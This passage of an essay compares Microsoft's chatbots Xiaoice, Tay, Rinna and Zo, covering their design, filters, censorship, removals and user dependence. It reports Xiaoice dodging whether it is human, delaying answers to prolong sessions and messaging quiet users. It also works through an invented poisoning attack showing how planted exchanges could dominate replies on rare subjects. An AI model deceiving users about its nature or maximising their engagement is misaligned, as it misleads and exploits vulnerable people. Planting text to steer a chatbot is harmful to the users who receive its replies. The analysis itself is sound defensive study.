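| First | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million | Retrieved replies |
| Second | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million | None listed |
| Third | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million | None listed |
| Fourth | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million | Specialised chat about music and films |
| Fifth | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million | Neural generation |
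| Sixth | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million | New models of empathy |

These figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who used "active users" to mean subscribers, some of whom may hardly have used the chatbot. All the growth in CPS came before neural generation. The team attributed the flat CPS after 2016 to the many new skills that shorten conversations, which is plausible but hard to check. When they tested the new empathy models on Weibo, CPS did not change significantly, though the number of active users there rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. So an improvement that the team itself considered important could leave CPS unchanged.

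The Xiaoice team's most striking claim is that its chatbot's 23 turns beat the average of 9 for conversations between people. The 9-turn average comes from the team's own user study, and they did not report who took part or whether they were friends, strangers or colleagues arranging a meeting. People also end conversations for good reasons, such as having settled the matter or needing to sleep. The comparison shows that users were willing to talk to Xiaoice for a long time, but it is weak evidence that the conversations were better than human ones.

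A chatbot scores higher on CPS when it keeps the user typing. In one example from Shum and colleagues, a user asks Xiaoice what time it is. Xiaoice could answer immediately, but it replies with something else to draw the user out and gives the time only at the end of the conversation. The delay would be a failure for a search engine, but it counts as a success under CPS.

CPS, the average number of conversation turns per session, doesn't measure whether replies are true or decent, whether the user is better off afterwards, or why the user is talking. A troll who spends fifty turns goading a chatbot into a slur raises the average more than a contented user who leaves after five. Judged by CPS alone, Tay's exchanges with 4chan users might have looked like a success.

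The longest recorded session with Xiaoice in China ran to 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes, about four turns a minute. Shum and colleagues presented such sessions as evidence of Xiaoice's value in people's daily lives. Zhou and colleagues also listed them, but said they had limited sessions to 30 minutes for the sake of users' health. In their ethics section, they asked whether a user should stay in control if she is cutting herself off from everyone but the chatbot, and suggested that Xiaoice could tell people to go to bed if they start something long at two in the morning. They evidently saw that their measure, conversation-turns per session (CPS), could reward behaviour that was bad for users, but they kept it as the goal and added limits to the system.

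### An affectionate 18-year-old

On the messaging service WeChat, Xiaoice's persona was an 18-year-old girl who was "reliable, sympathetic, affectionate" and funny, and who knew a great deal without showing off. When a user asked whether it had also been 18 the year before, Xiaoice said it had wished to stay 18 forever and the wish had come true. Shum and colleagues described Xiaoice as 19, while Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* introduced it as 17 in July 2014. Microsoft also designed different personas for different countries and platforms.

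The team based this persona on user data. They collected conversations from millions of people and marked each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether their conversations contained things like swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests. Most of the "desired" users were young women, so the team made Xiaoice a young woman. The reasoning is a little odd, since an older or male character could presumably be polite too, but the team had chosen civility as the model for Xiaoice's character before they chose her age.

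Xiaoice used its persona to decide which sentences to keep. Insults do not fit a sympathetic and affectionate girl, so a persona filter would remove many of them even if nobody had listed the offensive words. The same filter would have worked less well for Tay, which Microsoft advertised as having "zero chill", because some rudeness would have been in character.

The persona also led Xiaoice to be evasive about what it was. In one conversation that Zhou and colleagues reproduced, a new user asks whether it is human. "Well, you'll know it after chatting with me more," it replies. When the user asks whether it isn't an AI chatbot, Xiaoice says, "So what? I won't be indifferent to you." This comes close to an admission, and Xiaoice mentions its 200 skills a moment later, so the user was probably not deceived for long. But its first answer avoided the question and used it to encourage more chatting.

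Over the following weeks, Xiaoice told the man that it was going to play with its phone before going to sleep. When a woman turned him down, it said that somebody had turned it down the same day. By then he was talking to it almost every day. He may have understood all this as play. In another of the published conversations, a woman says she knows Xiaoice is a robot but is glad of its company anyway.

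Zhou and colleagues were stricter in the ethics section, where they wrote that a chatbot's makers must never leave people unsure whether they are chatting with a person or a program. They also quoted guidelines that Apple had used for its assistant Siri, which forbid an artificial being to claim to be human or to let the user believe it by omission. Xiaoice's first answer, in the conversation on the paper's second page, violates those guidelines, but Zhou and colleagues did not comment on the conflict.

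Xiaoice was good at avoiding other awkward questions. When the man asked whether it had ever been in love, it said that was its little secret, and when he pressed, it asked how it could tell a secret so easily. Shum and colleagues described a more systematic technique, in which the program ranks replies higher at every turn if they are slightly closer to a chosen topic, gradually leading the user there. They presented it as a way to make conversations more positive, but it could equally draw a user away from subjects on which the chatbot was likely to say something regrettable.

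### Users' words in the store

The stored exchanges matter most for the comparison with Tay. After the launch in 2014, the team began adding Xiaoice's own conversations to the material from the internet. By May 2018 they had collected more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies. Zhou and colleagues reported that 70% of Xiaoice's replies came from its own past conversations.

Xiaoice learned from its users, a feature that many people blamed for Tay's failure. Reusing conversations does not seem to be enough to ruin a chatbot, since Xiaoice did it long before Tay appeared without running into trouble.

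It is less clear whose words Xiaoice reused. If the store kept only Xiaoice's replies as answers, the program matched new messages against users' earlier ones and repeated things it had said before. If the store also kept users' answers to Xiaoice, the program could later repeat their sentences as its own. Zhou and colleagues wrote only that the conversations were "generated by XiaoIce and her users", which could mean either. If the store held only Xiaoice's own replies, an attacker would have to get Xiaoice to say something offensive before it could reuse the remark. But the team also collected material from public forums, where anyone could write both halves of an exchange.

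The main defence was to filter exchanges before they entered the searchable store. The program labelled each exchange much as it labelled a live message, and kept only those whose answers were empathetic and suited the persona. It also removed exchanges that contained personal information, inappropriate content, garbled code or spelling mistakes. Sentences from lectures and news reports went through a similar process. Removing personal information also mattered for privacy, since a person who confided in Xiaoice would not want a stranger to receive the details.

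Staff could not have done this by reading, because one person going through one exchange a second without sleep would need about 950 years to finish 30 billion. Pandorabots could have a supervisor approve whatever its chatbots remembered globally, but at Xiaoice's scale software had to make nearly all of these decisions.

Xiaoice also filtered messages during conversations, answering improper ones with an editorial response. Shum and colleagues wrote that the system learned to recognise inappropriate content from users. The neural generator benefited indirectly because the team trained it on the cleaned store, but it could still combine acceptable words into an unacceptable reply. Neither group defined "inappropriate" precisely, so an outsider cannot tell, for example, how much of the filtering was political.

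A stored reply can also become offensive when it answers a different message. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that even a plain "Yes" from Xiaoice could offend in the wrong context. No filter would have removed a "Yes" that first answered a question about whether it was raining, but the same word is appalling as an answer to whether some group of people deserves to die. To prevent this, the program has to judge the reply together with the new message. The ranking model did compare the two, but mainly for relevance and tone.

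When Tay launched in March 2016, Xiaoice was in its third generation and would not use a neural network to write replies for more than a year. It mostly selected existing text, which staff could in principle find and delete. The 70% figure is from about two years later, and nobody has published the share for 2016. But Xiaoice had had more than 10 billion conversations by August 2015, so the team had plenty of its own material to draw on.

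The published design of Xiaoice includes nothing that works like Tay's "repeat after me" command. If a reply merely repeated what the user had said, the program treated that as a sign that it should change the subject. The team made this rule because it considered echoes boring, but the rule would also have made it harder for users to dictate what Xiaoice said. However, Zhou and colleagues did not list all 230 skills, and a keyword could have triggered a hand-written skill that copied the user's words.

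### An invented case of planted text

A few thousand trolls could probably make little difference to most of Xiaoice's conversations, because its store held 30 billion exchanges, but they could have more influence when a subject was rare.

Suppose a group plants 1,000 hostile exchanges about failing an exam, on which the store already has 2 million ordinary exchanges, and another 1,000 about a little-known village official, on whom it has 20. *All the numbers in this example are invented, except for the limit of 400 candidates.* If the planted exchanges match a user's question exactly as well as the ordinary ones do, the expected number of planted lines among the 400 candidates is 400 multiplied by the planted share of all exchanges on that subject.

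For the exam, that is 400 × 1,000 ÷ 2,001,000, or about 0.2 planted lines per search. Fewer than one search in five would find even one, and it would have to compete with 399 ordinary lines. For the official, it is 400 × 1,000 ÷ 1,020, or about 392, so nearly every stored exchange the program found would be hostile.

| Invented example | Failing an exam | The village official |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exchanges | 2,000,000 | 20 |
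| Planted exchanges | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Planted lines among the candidates, without a filter | about 0.2 of 400 | about 392 of 400 |
| Planted exchanges left after a filter that catches 99% | 10 | 10 |
| Planted lines among the candidates, with the filter | about 0.002 of 400 | 10 of 30 |

The other 30 billion exchanges don't affect the official's column because they are about something else. The neural generator and the lecture and news texts could add as many as 420 more candidates, which would make the planted lines a smaller share of the total. But those candidates would probably fit the question less well, since the sources contain so little about the official. The ranking model might then favour the planted lines as the closest match.

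Planting exchanges could also keep the program from using the editorial response, which the staff wrote. Without the attack, the program might find no good enough reply about such an obscure person and change the subject, which would be safe. The planted exchanges give it 1,000 answers to the question being asked, so it no longer needs the staff's response.

The filters therefore have to catch almost every planted exchange. In the example, a filter that catches 99% of them is far more than enough for the exam, but for the official it leaves 10 hostile lines beside 20 ordinary ones, a third of the total. To cut that share to one in a hundred, the filter would have to catch about 9,998 of every 10,000 planted exchanges.

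The program would probably discard crude insults early because they would clash with the affectionate persona. A kindly worded lie that the official had stolen from a school would be harder to catch, since it could fit the persona and contain no forbidden word. Staff could send every message that named the official to an editorial response, but only after they noticed the attack.

An attacker can also create a rare subject. A group could plant its lines under a question about exams that nobody else would ask, then publish the question and invite people to try it. Ordinary students would never see the planted replies, but anyone who wanted a screenshot could get one. News is similarly vulnerable for a short time, because the store has almost nothing about a scandal on its first day.

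How well Xiaoice would have withstood planted text depends on how much its filters missed. Zhou and colleagues reported tests of the topic changes, the empathy models, the different sources of candidate replies and the comments on photographs, but gave no error rate for the filters. They also reported no attempts, successful or not, to plant text in the store.

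## Why Xiaoice lasted in China

Xiaoice lasted in China, although the Chinese company Tencent, which owns the messaging services WeChat and QQ, removed it from one or the other in 2014, 2017 and 2019. Each time, it stayed on other platforms or moved to new ones, and it eventually returned to both services. Writers who compare Microsoft's chatbots often describe it as the one that did not collapse, which is true only in a narrow sense given these removals. Many English-language reports call it Xiaobing, which is closer to the Chinese name and means "little ice".

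### Three removals

Microsoft launched Xiaoice on WeChat on 29 May 2014 by releasing 100,000 accounts with the same name and picture. On 1 June Tencent deleted almost all of them. Many had belonged to group chats and disappeared within two hours without notice, according to a Microsoft statement in the South China Morning Post's *WeChat, Microsoft trade fire over 'killing' of chatbot*.

Tencent removed Xiaoice three days after its launch, as the South China Morning Post reported, though other accounts suggest six days. Gao (2014), in *Microsoft cries 'murder' after suspension of Xiaobing robot*, called the chatbot six days old, but that seems to be its age on 3 June, when China Daily published the article. Global Voices' *Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun? Annoying? Creepy?) Chatbot Taking Over China's Weibo* later wrote that Tencent had removed Xiaoice after six days, probably repeating the same figure.

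Tencent said that Xiaoice could leak people's chat history and published screenshots of the chatbot replying in "lewd language". It also accused Microsoft of creating spam accounts and prompting users to add Xiaoice to their group chats. Microsoft denied the allegations. It told China Daily that Xiaoice was just an entertainment tool and that the customer information it stored temporarily was safe. It called Xiaoice's removal the "brutal murder" of an "innocent girl". The companies also disagreed about whether they had a deal. Microsoft had announced an exclusive partnership, but Tencent said it had nothing to do with Xiaoice.

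An outsider can't settle the privacy question from these statements. Tencent may also have had a commercial motive. Eric Jing, Xiaoice's head developer, had told China Daily that Microsoft wanted to use the chatbot to enter mobile search through WeChat. Bing had 0.9% of the Chinese search market at the time.

About a month later Microsoft relaunched Xiaoice on Weibo, a public network much like Twitter. By 2017 it was also on QQ, where it ran alongside BabyQ, a chatbot that the Beijing company Turing Robot had developed with Tencent. In early August 2017 Tencent took both offline. BabyQ had told users that it did not love the Communist Party. Xiaoice had said that its "China dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping's, was to go to America. Liu reported in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’* that QQ displayed a notice saying the service was under maintenance.

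The evidence that Xiaoice made the remark is a screenshot, and sources disagree about which bot made it and which platform the bots were on. Taipei Times (2017) attributed it to Xiaoice, while Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party* attributed it to BabyQ. *Programmatic Dreams* (Xu, 2018), an academic study of the two bots, placed them on WeChat, not QQ. The more common attribution to Xiaoice is probably right, because the Financial Times, which Walker quoted, traced the remark to a particular image of Xiaoice on Weibo. Some users could still reach Xiaoice for a short time after the removal. When asked about patriotism, it replied that it was having its period and wanted a rest.

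Nobody outside the companies and the government knows whether officials ordered this removal. Tencent said only that independent companies provided the chatbots and that the services would resume "after improvements". Liu wrote that the removal might have been self-censorship or a government order. Radio Free Asia mentioned online claims that the internet police had invited BabyQ's programmers to "drink tea", a euphemism for questioning. These claims are unconfirmed and do not concern Xiaoice's staff.

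Tencent removed Xiaoice from WeChat again in 2019. According to the South China Morning Post, a message on Xiaoice's page said that it had violated a regulation on public accounts but didn't explain how. Neither Tencent nor Microsoft answered the newspaper's questions. Some Weibo users suspected that the reason was political, mainly because of what had happened in 2017.

Xiaoice's removals did not closely resemble what happened to Tay. Users dictated posts to Tay until Microsoft withdrew it. Another company decided to remove Xiaoice, and the reports of those removals do not describe users organising to control its replies.

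The 2017 case comes closest, since Xiaoice said something that Microsoft surely did not want it to say. Zhang Jinjun, an internet entrepreneur, told Radio Free Asia that he thought the misbehaviour came from uncensored data and perhaps from people who had chatted with the bots. He may be right, but Xiaoice could have made the remark without anyone deliberately teaching it. Most of its replies were existing sentences, many of them from the Chinese internet, and somebody may well have written this one as a joke.

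### Filtered replies

Even so, Xiaoice talked to far more people than Tay did, for years, without a disaster like Tay's. One possible reason is that it chose most of its replies from a collection the team had filtered, so a few attackers would have struggled to change what it said to other users.

Tay seems to have had weaker protection. Soon after Tay failed, Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher at Microsoft, asked his language specialists to find out what had gone wrong. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures, they quickly decided that Tay's developers had overlooked basic good practice. Even cruder chatbots usually had lists of forbidden words, but nothing limited the kind of data Tay would learn from.

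This is about the closest thing to an internal diagnosis of Tay in the public record. It gives some support to the idea that Tay learned from its users, but it is brief and second-hand, and it gives no details of what Tay learned.

Xiaoice's own filters let a lot through in its early days. Its developers admitted to China Daily in 2014 that it could be too talkative and cynical, because it had learned to speak from online conversations in which people wrote informally and often explicitly about sex. Gao put the collection at roughly 15 million snippets. When a Weibo user asked about Ma Huateng, the founder of Tencent, Xiaoice replied "Grass Mud Horse", a Chinese internet pun on an obscene insult. Someone at Microsoft may have written that reply specifically for Ma, because Tencent had just removed Xiaoice from WeChat.

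The filters did not keep Xiaoice polite, and in 2017 they missed a remark about the most famous slogan in Chinese politics. They could still have blocked much worse messages, like those Tay posted. This explanation is plausible because it has a mechanism, but it is hard to test without the filters' error rates.

### Private conversations

Most people on WeChat talked to Xiaoice alone or in a small group. It was busiest from 11.30pm to 1am, when users talked about their day or became emotional, according to The Independent's *‘Much less demanding and more manageable’*. An offensive reply at that hour would normally have reached one person, who might not have told anyone.

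Weibo was different because anyone there could see Xiaoice's exchanges. According to a post from its account, Xiaoice had held millions of conversations by the end of its first day on the site. It also annoyed people by leaving spam-like comments under popular posts, so Microsoft announced three rules. Xiaoice would talk only to friends and followers, join a discussion only when someone tagged it, and not be noticeably faster or cleverer than a human.

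The rules didn't help much, because people kept tagging it. Zhou Hongyi, the head of the internet company 360, complained that Xiaoice was filling Weibo's comments with flirting, nonsense and insults, and asked to meet its product manager. His complaint attracted more than 64,000 comments. Global Voices estimated that Xiaoice wrote about a third of them.

Xiaoice had therefore faced a large, mischievous crowd on a Twitter-like network nearly two years before Tay did, and had become only a nuisance. Privacy cannot fully explain its survival. The episode also makes Microsoft's surprise in 2016 a little harder to excuse. The company had already seen how quickly people in public find out what makes a chatbot respond and then do it repeatedly, although the Weibo crowd does not seem to have been trying to make Xiaoice racist.

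Private chats can also become public. A screenshot of the remark about America caused trouble, and Tencent used screenshots against Xiaoice in 2014. Private conversation probably limited how many bad replies became scandals, but it did not improve the replies.

### Users who wanted company

Many of Xiaoice's users had no wish to embarrass it. CNNMoney's *Microsoft's Chinese chatbot won't talk about Tiananmen or Xi Jinping* reported that a quarter of Xiaoice's users had told it they loved it. A 26-year-old woman told Chen (2021) that telling Xiaoice her troubles relieved a lot of pressure, and that therapy was expensive and not necessarily effective. People who use a chatbot this way have little reason to trick it into using a slur, and they may be upset if somebody else does.

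Plenty of users liked to provoke Xiaoice. In a July 2014 interview that Nautilus quoted, a journalist from the newspaper Southern Weekly asked Xiaoice why it did not get angry when so many people insulted and mocked it, and Xiaoice told the journalist to ask its father.

Others tried to make it talk about forbidden politics. Su Yutong, a Chinese dissident living in Germany, raised several banned topics with it and posted the results on Twitter. When another question contained the words "topple the Communist Party", Xiaoice answered, "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab." Staff probably wrote that reply in advance. If so, they expected people to try to trap the chatbot, something Microsoft said it had not anticipated well enough with Tay.

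The difference may lie partly in what users tried to make the chatbots say. Tay's attackers wanted racist and misogynist posts, which would cause outrage in the United States. A Chinese user who wanted to cause Microsoft the most trouble would have sought political statements, which could also get the user into trouble. So fewer people may have tried, and those who did may have been careful about publishing the results.

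Xiaoice may also have said bigoted things that never became news, or that foreign journalists never noticed. English-language coverage of its failures is mostly about politics, sex and privacy. The lack of a famous racist post by Xiaoice is therefore fairly weak evidence that users never got it to write one.

### Censorship by the state, the platforms and Microsoft

In November 2016, CNNMoney asked Xiaoice about sensitive subjects. It evaded questions about Xi Jinping and the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests. When asked about the Dalai Lama, it replied, "If you like me, why would you talk like this to me?" It also avoided talking about Donald Trump, who had just won the American presidential election. China Digital Times, a website that follows Chinese censorship, had reported similar evasions, including one about "Steamed Bun Xi", a mocking nickname for the president of China.

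Microsoft declined to comment to CNNMoney but then partly confirmed the reports. *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (Lui, 2016) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have implemented filtering on a range of topics." The spokesperson said the filtering was meant to give everyone the best experience but would not say which topics it covered. Xiaoice's refusal to discuss Trump suggests that the filtering went beyond the Chinese state's usual taboos, and that Microsoft may have wanted to avoid political arguments in general.

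Patrick Poon, a researcher at Amnesty International, said that if Microsoft had programmed Xiaoice to avoid these subjects, it was legitimising the Chinese government's efforts to make foreign companies suppress free speech. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* classes a company's filtering as censorship if the government has asked for it, formally or informally, and can punish a company that refuses, and as content moderation if the company is merely applying its own rules. By this definition, Xiaoice's silence on Tiananmen is almost certainly censorship, even though no order to Microsoft is public. Its silence on swearing could be content moderation.

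Microsoft also filtered political material in its Chinese search service. *Missing Links* (2023), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, found that the service hid certain political and religious websites depending on the user's search terms. The platforms WeChat and Weibo also had their own filters. In July 2015, police began the "709 Crackdown", a campaign against nearly 250 human rights lawyers, activists and staff. Citizen Lab's *We Chat (But Not about Everything)* found that a good portion of the discussion of this campaign never reached the platforms' users in China.

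Ars Technica journalist Peter Bright suggested in 2016 that this environment might explain why Xiaoice had not turned nasty. He wrote that censorship, and the restraint of users who fear losing their accounts, "may well protect the bot" (quoted by Santa Clara University). Nobody could teach Xiaoice about Tiananmen, he argued, because the platform would delete the messages.

Later tests suggest that this example was too strong. Xiaoice replied to CNNMoney's questions, so they evidently reached it, and at least some of the avoidance happened in the chatbot itself. Citizen Lab's research is about political speech, and a filter that stops people discussing arrested lawyers may not stop a racist joke or an insult to women. Although censorship explains very well why Xiaoice wouldn't discuss Xi Jinping, it is a much less convincing explanation for why the chatbot never became known for the kind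 of abuse that Tay posted.

Censorship also made it harder to keep Xiaoice running. QQ removed the chatbot over a remark about America that would have been a harmless joke from an American chatbot, about eight months after Microsoft had confirmed that it filtered topics. The state and the platforms may have protected Xiaoice from some of its users, but they also punished mistakes that nobody would have noticed in another country.

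The best evidence that Xiaoice filtered political topics comes from November 2016, eight months after Tay failed. It doesn't show what Microsoft knew before Tay, because the company could have tightened Xiaoice's controls in response to the failure. One earlier sign comes from 2014, when a Global Voices contributor asked Xiaoice to name China's past leaders or the Chinese winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, and it replied that it had no idea about all that. This looks like a filter, though a chatbot with no relevant material stored might have said the same.

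### Is it just culture?

Some people combined these last two explanations into a broader claim that each society gets the chatbot it deserves. SoraNews24 (2016) said this half in jest of Tay and Rinna, Microsoft's chatbot in Japan. It found it only natural, given the two countries' internet cultures, that Tay was praising Hitler while Rinna complained about hay fever and obsessed over anime. Santa Clara University's article took a darker view of China, suggesting that people who had to censor their own conversations might find a chatbot's inauthentic voice less jarring.

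Lee's apology had already pointed toward this explanation by stressing the difference in culture. The explanation suits Microsoft because it shifts attention from Tay's design to the character of Twitter's users. Horvitz's account is the best objection to it. If Tay's developers left out basic safeguards, national culture isn't needed to explain why Tay failed and Xiaoice did not.

The explanation also assumes that people who share a culture behave alike. The people who confided in Xiaoice late at night and those who insulted it on Weibo were all Chinese internet users. Microsoft's other chatbots allow a rough check on how much nationality mattered.

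### Rinna in Japan and Ruuh in India

Rinna had the persona of a Japanese schoolgirl and was already running on Twitter and the messaging service Line when Tay launched. For months it had talked mostly about harmless subjects such as cartoons. Then reports of Tay's posts reached Japan, and within about a day people were asking Rinna about Hitler too.

In some of the replies that Kotaku translated, Rinna said that it loved Hitler when told to praise him, and agreed when asked whether it respected him or considered him a god. But when a user asked, "You hate Hitler?", it answered that it hated him as well. It was going along with the premise of each question, and had no more formed an opinion of Hitler than Tay had of feminism. It also responded to "Heil Hitler" with "Heil Brocken", apparently a reference to a character in the wrestling comic *Kinnikuman*.

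This is hard to reconcile with the cultural explanation, since Japanese internet culture can't have changed overnight. The users had simply heard about a new game. Yet Microsoft kept Rinna running, and the replies caused nothing like the outcry over Tay. Whether a chatbot "collapses" depends on how the public and its owner react as well as on what it says.

Rinna alarmed people again in October 2016, when it started a blog and within days wrote that it hated everyone and wanted to disappear. Brown's *Microsoft Japan's A.I. Teenage Chatbot Grows Depressed* explained that the blog had the same name as a television series of strange tales in which Rinna was about to appear. The posts were almost certainly publicity for the programme, so they are not evidence of how Rinna's technology behaved. Jezebel's *Microsoft's Japanese schoolgirl AI has fallen into a deep, creepy depression* treated them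 as a breakdown.

Microsoft launched Ruuh, an English-language chatbot for India, on 7 February 2017, less than a year after Tay, and described it as a "limited pilot program", according to BetaNews' *Microsoft launches English-speaking chatbot in India* (2017). It chatted about Bollywood, music and travel. At first people could use it only through Facebook Messenger. Microsoft later added Skype and then a website that required no account, as MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches a dedicated mobile website for users to chat with Ruuh* reported. By its ninth month Ruuh had held 17 million conversations, according to The Better India's *How This Desi Chatbot Could Help Handloom Weavers in India!*. It never became known for a scandal, and how it ended is poorly documented.

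| Chatbot | Country | Where people talked to it | Best-known trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaoice | China | WeChat, QQ, Weibo and others | Three removals by Tencent |
| Rinna | Japan | Line and Twitter | Approving replies about Hitler |
| Tay | United States | Twitter, Kik, GroupMe | Racist and misogynist posts; withdrawn by Microsoft |
| Ruuh | India | Messenger, then Skype and its own website | No widely known scandal |

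These chatbots form a rough natural experiment, and the results count against some of the stronger claims. Rinna lasted on public Twitter in a country without China's political censorship, so a chatbot can survive without privacy or political censorship. Ruuh had millions of conversations in English, so English-speaking users do not ruin every chatbot. In the United States, Zo lasted more than two years with strict topic blocks, although it had embarrassments of its own.

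The comparison can't show which cause mattered most, because the chatbots differed in too many ways. Ruuh differed from Tay in its country, its platform and the size of its launch. Microsoft also released Ruuh after Tay, when its staff knew what could go wrong, so any safeguard they added then could explain the difference in outcome. Rinna is a more informative comparison because it came before Tay and shared a platform with it, but the two had different languages and personas, and nobody has published a comparison of their code. There were also only four or five chatbots, so a single feature, such as Tay's "repeat after me" command, could account for the only spectacular failure among them.

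Filtering and the apparent absence of such a command best explain why users never took control of Xiaoice. Privacy and friendly users probably made its failures rarer and less visible. Censorship explains its silence on political topics and at least some of its removals. If this is roughly right, Microsoft already knew some things in 2016 that it could have applied to Tay, especially about filtering and crowds on public networks. But it also had reason to mistake luck and a sympathetic audience for good design.

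### Dependence and a duller chatbot

A chatbot can harm its users in private without causing a public scandal. Xiaoice's team measured success by how long its conversations lasted, and by 2020 journalists were meeting people who had come to care a great deal about those conversations.

Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men* opens with Ming Xuan (a pseudonym), a 22-year-old who had been close to suicide after a breakup. He wrote to Xiaoice, it replied that it would always be there, and he went back to bed. Two years later he regarded Xiaoice as his girlfriend and the one thing that gave his life some meaning. He could also call it through a smart speaker in his bedroom, and their conversations were sometimes sexual.

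Another user, Liu Taolei, who has brittle bone disease, began messaging Xiaoice at 16. He talked to it night after night about poetry, politics and death, and called it the only person in the world that made him feel cared for. When he had been quiet for a while, Xiaoice messaged him unprompted, asking him to write and saying it was "very worried".

Li Di, who led the Xiaoice team and became chief executive of the separate company, told Sixth Tone that three-quarters of its Chinese users were male and that most came from small towns and villages. He said the company's software checked for signs of depression and suicidal thoughts, and Xiaoice sent supportive messages for several days after a user's breakup. He described its virtual partners as a "rebound", something to lean on while looking for a human partner, though some users plainly saw them differently.

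Chen Jing, a professor of digital humanities at Nanjing University, worried that chatbots like Xiaoice could addict vulnerable people and leave them open to exploitation. The article's evidence is a handful of interviews, so it can't show how common dependence was or whether Xiaoice made its users lonelier. Ming believed Xiaoice had saved his life, and he may be right. But it helped him by being always available and always kind, which could also make it hard to give up.

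Shen Hong, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, asked how Xiaoice should answer a man who expresses hatred of women after his girlfriend rejects him. Li replied that the company did not want Xiaoice to be a "moral guardian" and could only ensure that it didn't offend others. But a chatbot can avoid offending such a man by agreeing with him, which could do harm without producing a screenshot that embarrassed the company.

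After the removals, the developers built what Li called "an enormous filter system", which kept Xiaoice away from certain subjects, particularly sex and politics. He acknowledged that the filter made the chatbot "dumber". Long-term users noticed, and many felt betrayed. Ming gave Sixth Tone a list of complaints from a fan group on QQ. One member wrote that the company had used its fans to make Xiaoice clever and earn money, and ended with the plea "Please don't take her away."

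The filters made another removal less likely, which was good for the company and for anyone who would otherwise have lost Xiaoice altogether. But people who had grown attached to it had to accept a different companion without being asked.

### The spin-off and the rules of 2026

Microsoft turned Xiaoice into an independent company in July 2020. Harry Shum, formerly head of AI and research at Microsoft, became its chairman, and the company kept the Rinna brand in Japan. The next month the company introduced virtual partners whose name, gender, appearance and personality users could choose. Xiaoice was available on WeChat again by August 2021, when Chen reported that people were building virtual girlfriends and boyfriends there.

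At that point, Xiaoice had 150 million users in China alone according to Chen, but 10 million active users according to The Independent. The larger number may include many people who had tried the chatbot once or had it on their phone but rarely used it.

In 2023 the company began selling what it called GPT clones, chatbots that imitated celebrities and ordinary people, and it had launched more than 300 by June. It later lost its lead, and by 2026 its main app, X Eva, had closed and most of the founding team, including Li, had left. Xiaoice therefore lasted about a decade, with interruptions, and much of its decline came after Microsoft gave up control.

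China has since made rules for the kind of product that Xiaoice pioneered. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them with four other government departments on 10 April 2026, as Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. They took effect on 15 July. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) gives their full name as the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services.

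The rules cover services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Providers must carry out safety assessments, take measures against addiction and give extra protection to children and elderly people, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). CGTN (2026) reported that providers may not offer virtual partners to minors. Providers also must not design services to induce emotional dependence or replace real relationships for users of any age, according to Just Security.

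Xiaoice, as its team described it in 2018, would probably have had difficulty complying with that last rule. It had an affectionate persona, it contacted users who went quiet, and its makers' stated goal was to keep people talking over the long term. But they also wanted it to be good for users, and they set limits on long sessions, so a lawyer could argue either way. The rules leave companies to judge much of what counts as sustained emotional interaction.

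China's three leading AI companies responded to the rules by removing custom personas but left their general assistants alone, Just Security reported. Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years, lost him without a chance to say goodbye. She told Fortune (2026) that she cried for days, and compared the loss to being forced apart by their parents. The rules may prevent other people from becoming so attached, but the way the companies complied caused already attached users the kind of loss that Xiaoice's fans had feared in 2020.

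## How Zo handled politics, religion and race

Zo refused to discuss many of the subjects of Tay's worst posts, and it ran for more than two years without a scandal on Tay's scale. But it also rebuffed users who mentioned their religion in passing, and it insulted the Quran despite its refusals.

### A quieter launch

Microsoft released Zo early in December 2016 without announcing it. A Twitter user noticed it on the messaging app Kik, and MSPoweruser's *Zo is Microsoft's latest AI chatbot* called it "essentially a censored Tay" or an English version of Xiaoice. Kik users had to sign up for an invitation, which ITPro's *Microsoft reveals Zo chatbot as follow-up to Tay* described as an attempt to prevent abuse. *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot* (Vanian, 2016) found it unclear what Microsoft hoped to learn from Zo or why it had released the chatbot on only one app. A spokesperson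 told Vanian the company was "experimenting".

Microsoft (2016) officially announced Zo on 13 December and said it ran on the technology behind Xiaoice and Rinna. Zhou and colleagues count the United States among five countries where Microsoft released Xiaoice under various names, so they seem to have regarded Zo as a version of it. Zo later spread to Facebook Messenger, Skype, Twitter and GroupMe. BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had the same underlying technology as Tay, though Microsoft said Zo's was more evolved. Zo may have shared technology with both Xiaoice and Tay, since Xiaoice was the model for Tay, but Microsoft did not publish enough about Tay or Zo for outsiders to compare them. In 2018 a spokesperson told Quartz that Zo used neural networks, including a type called long short-term memory, which carries information from earlier words forward to later ones. The spokesperson also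 mentioned rules and "real-time human injection", which presumably means that staff could step in.

An article on Microsoft's website about the December announcement reported that Zo had already talked with more than 100,000 people in the United States, more than 5,000 of them for over an hour. Zo could hardly have reached that many people in a week if they all needed invitations, so it's plausible that it started earlier, but Microsoft has not confirmed this.

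Zo's launch differed from Tay's, which suggests Microsoft had learned some lessons. Zo began with invited users in private chats, where a bad reply would reach one person, and came to Twitter only later. In the same article, Microsoft said that Zo still learned from human interactions and had "strong checks and balances" to protect it from exploitation. Microsoft did not say there whether one user's words could reach another user.

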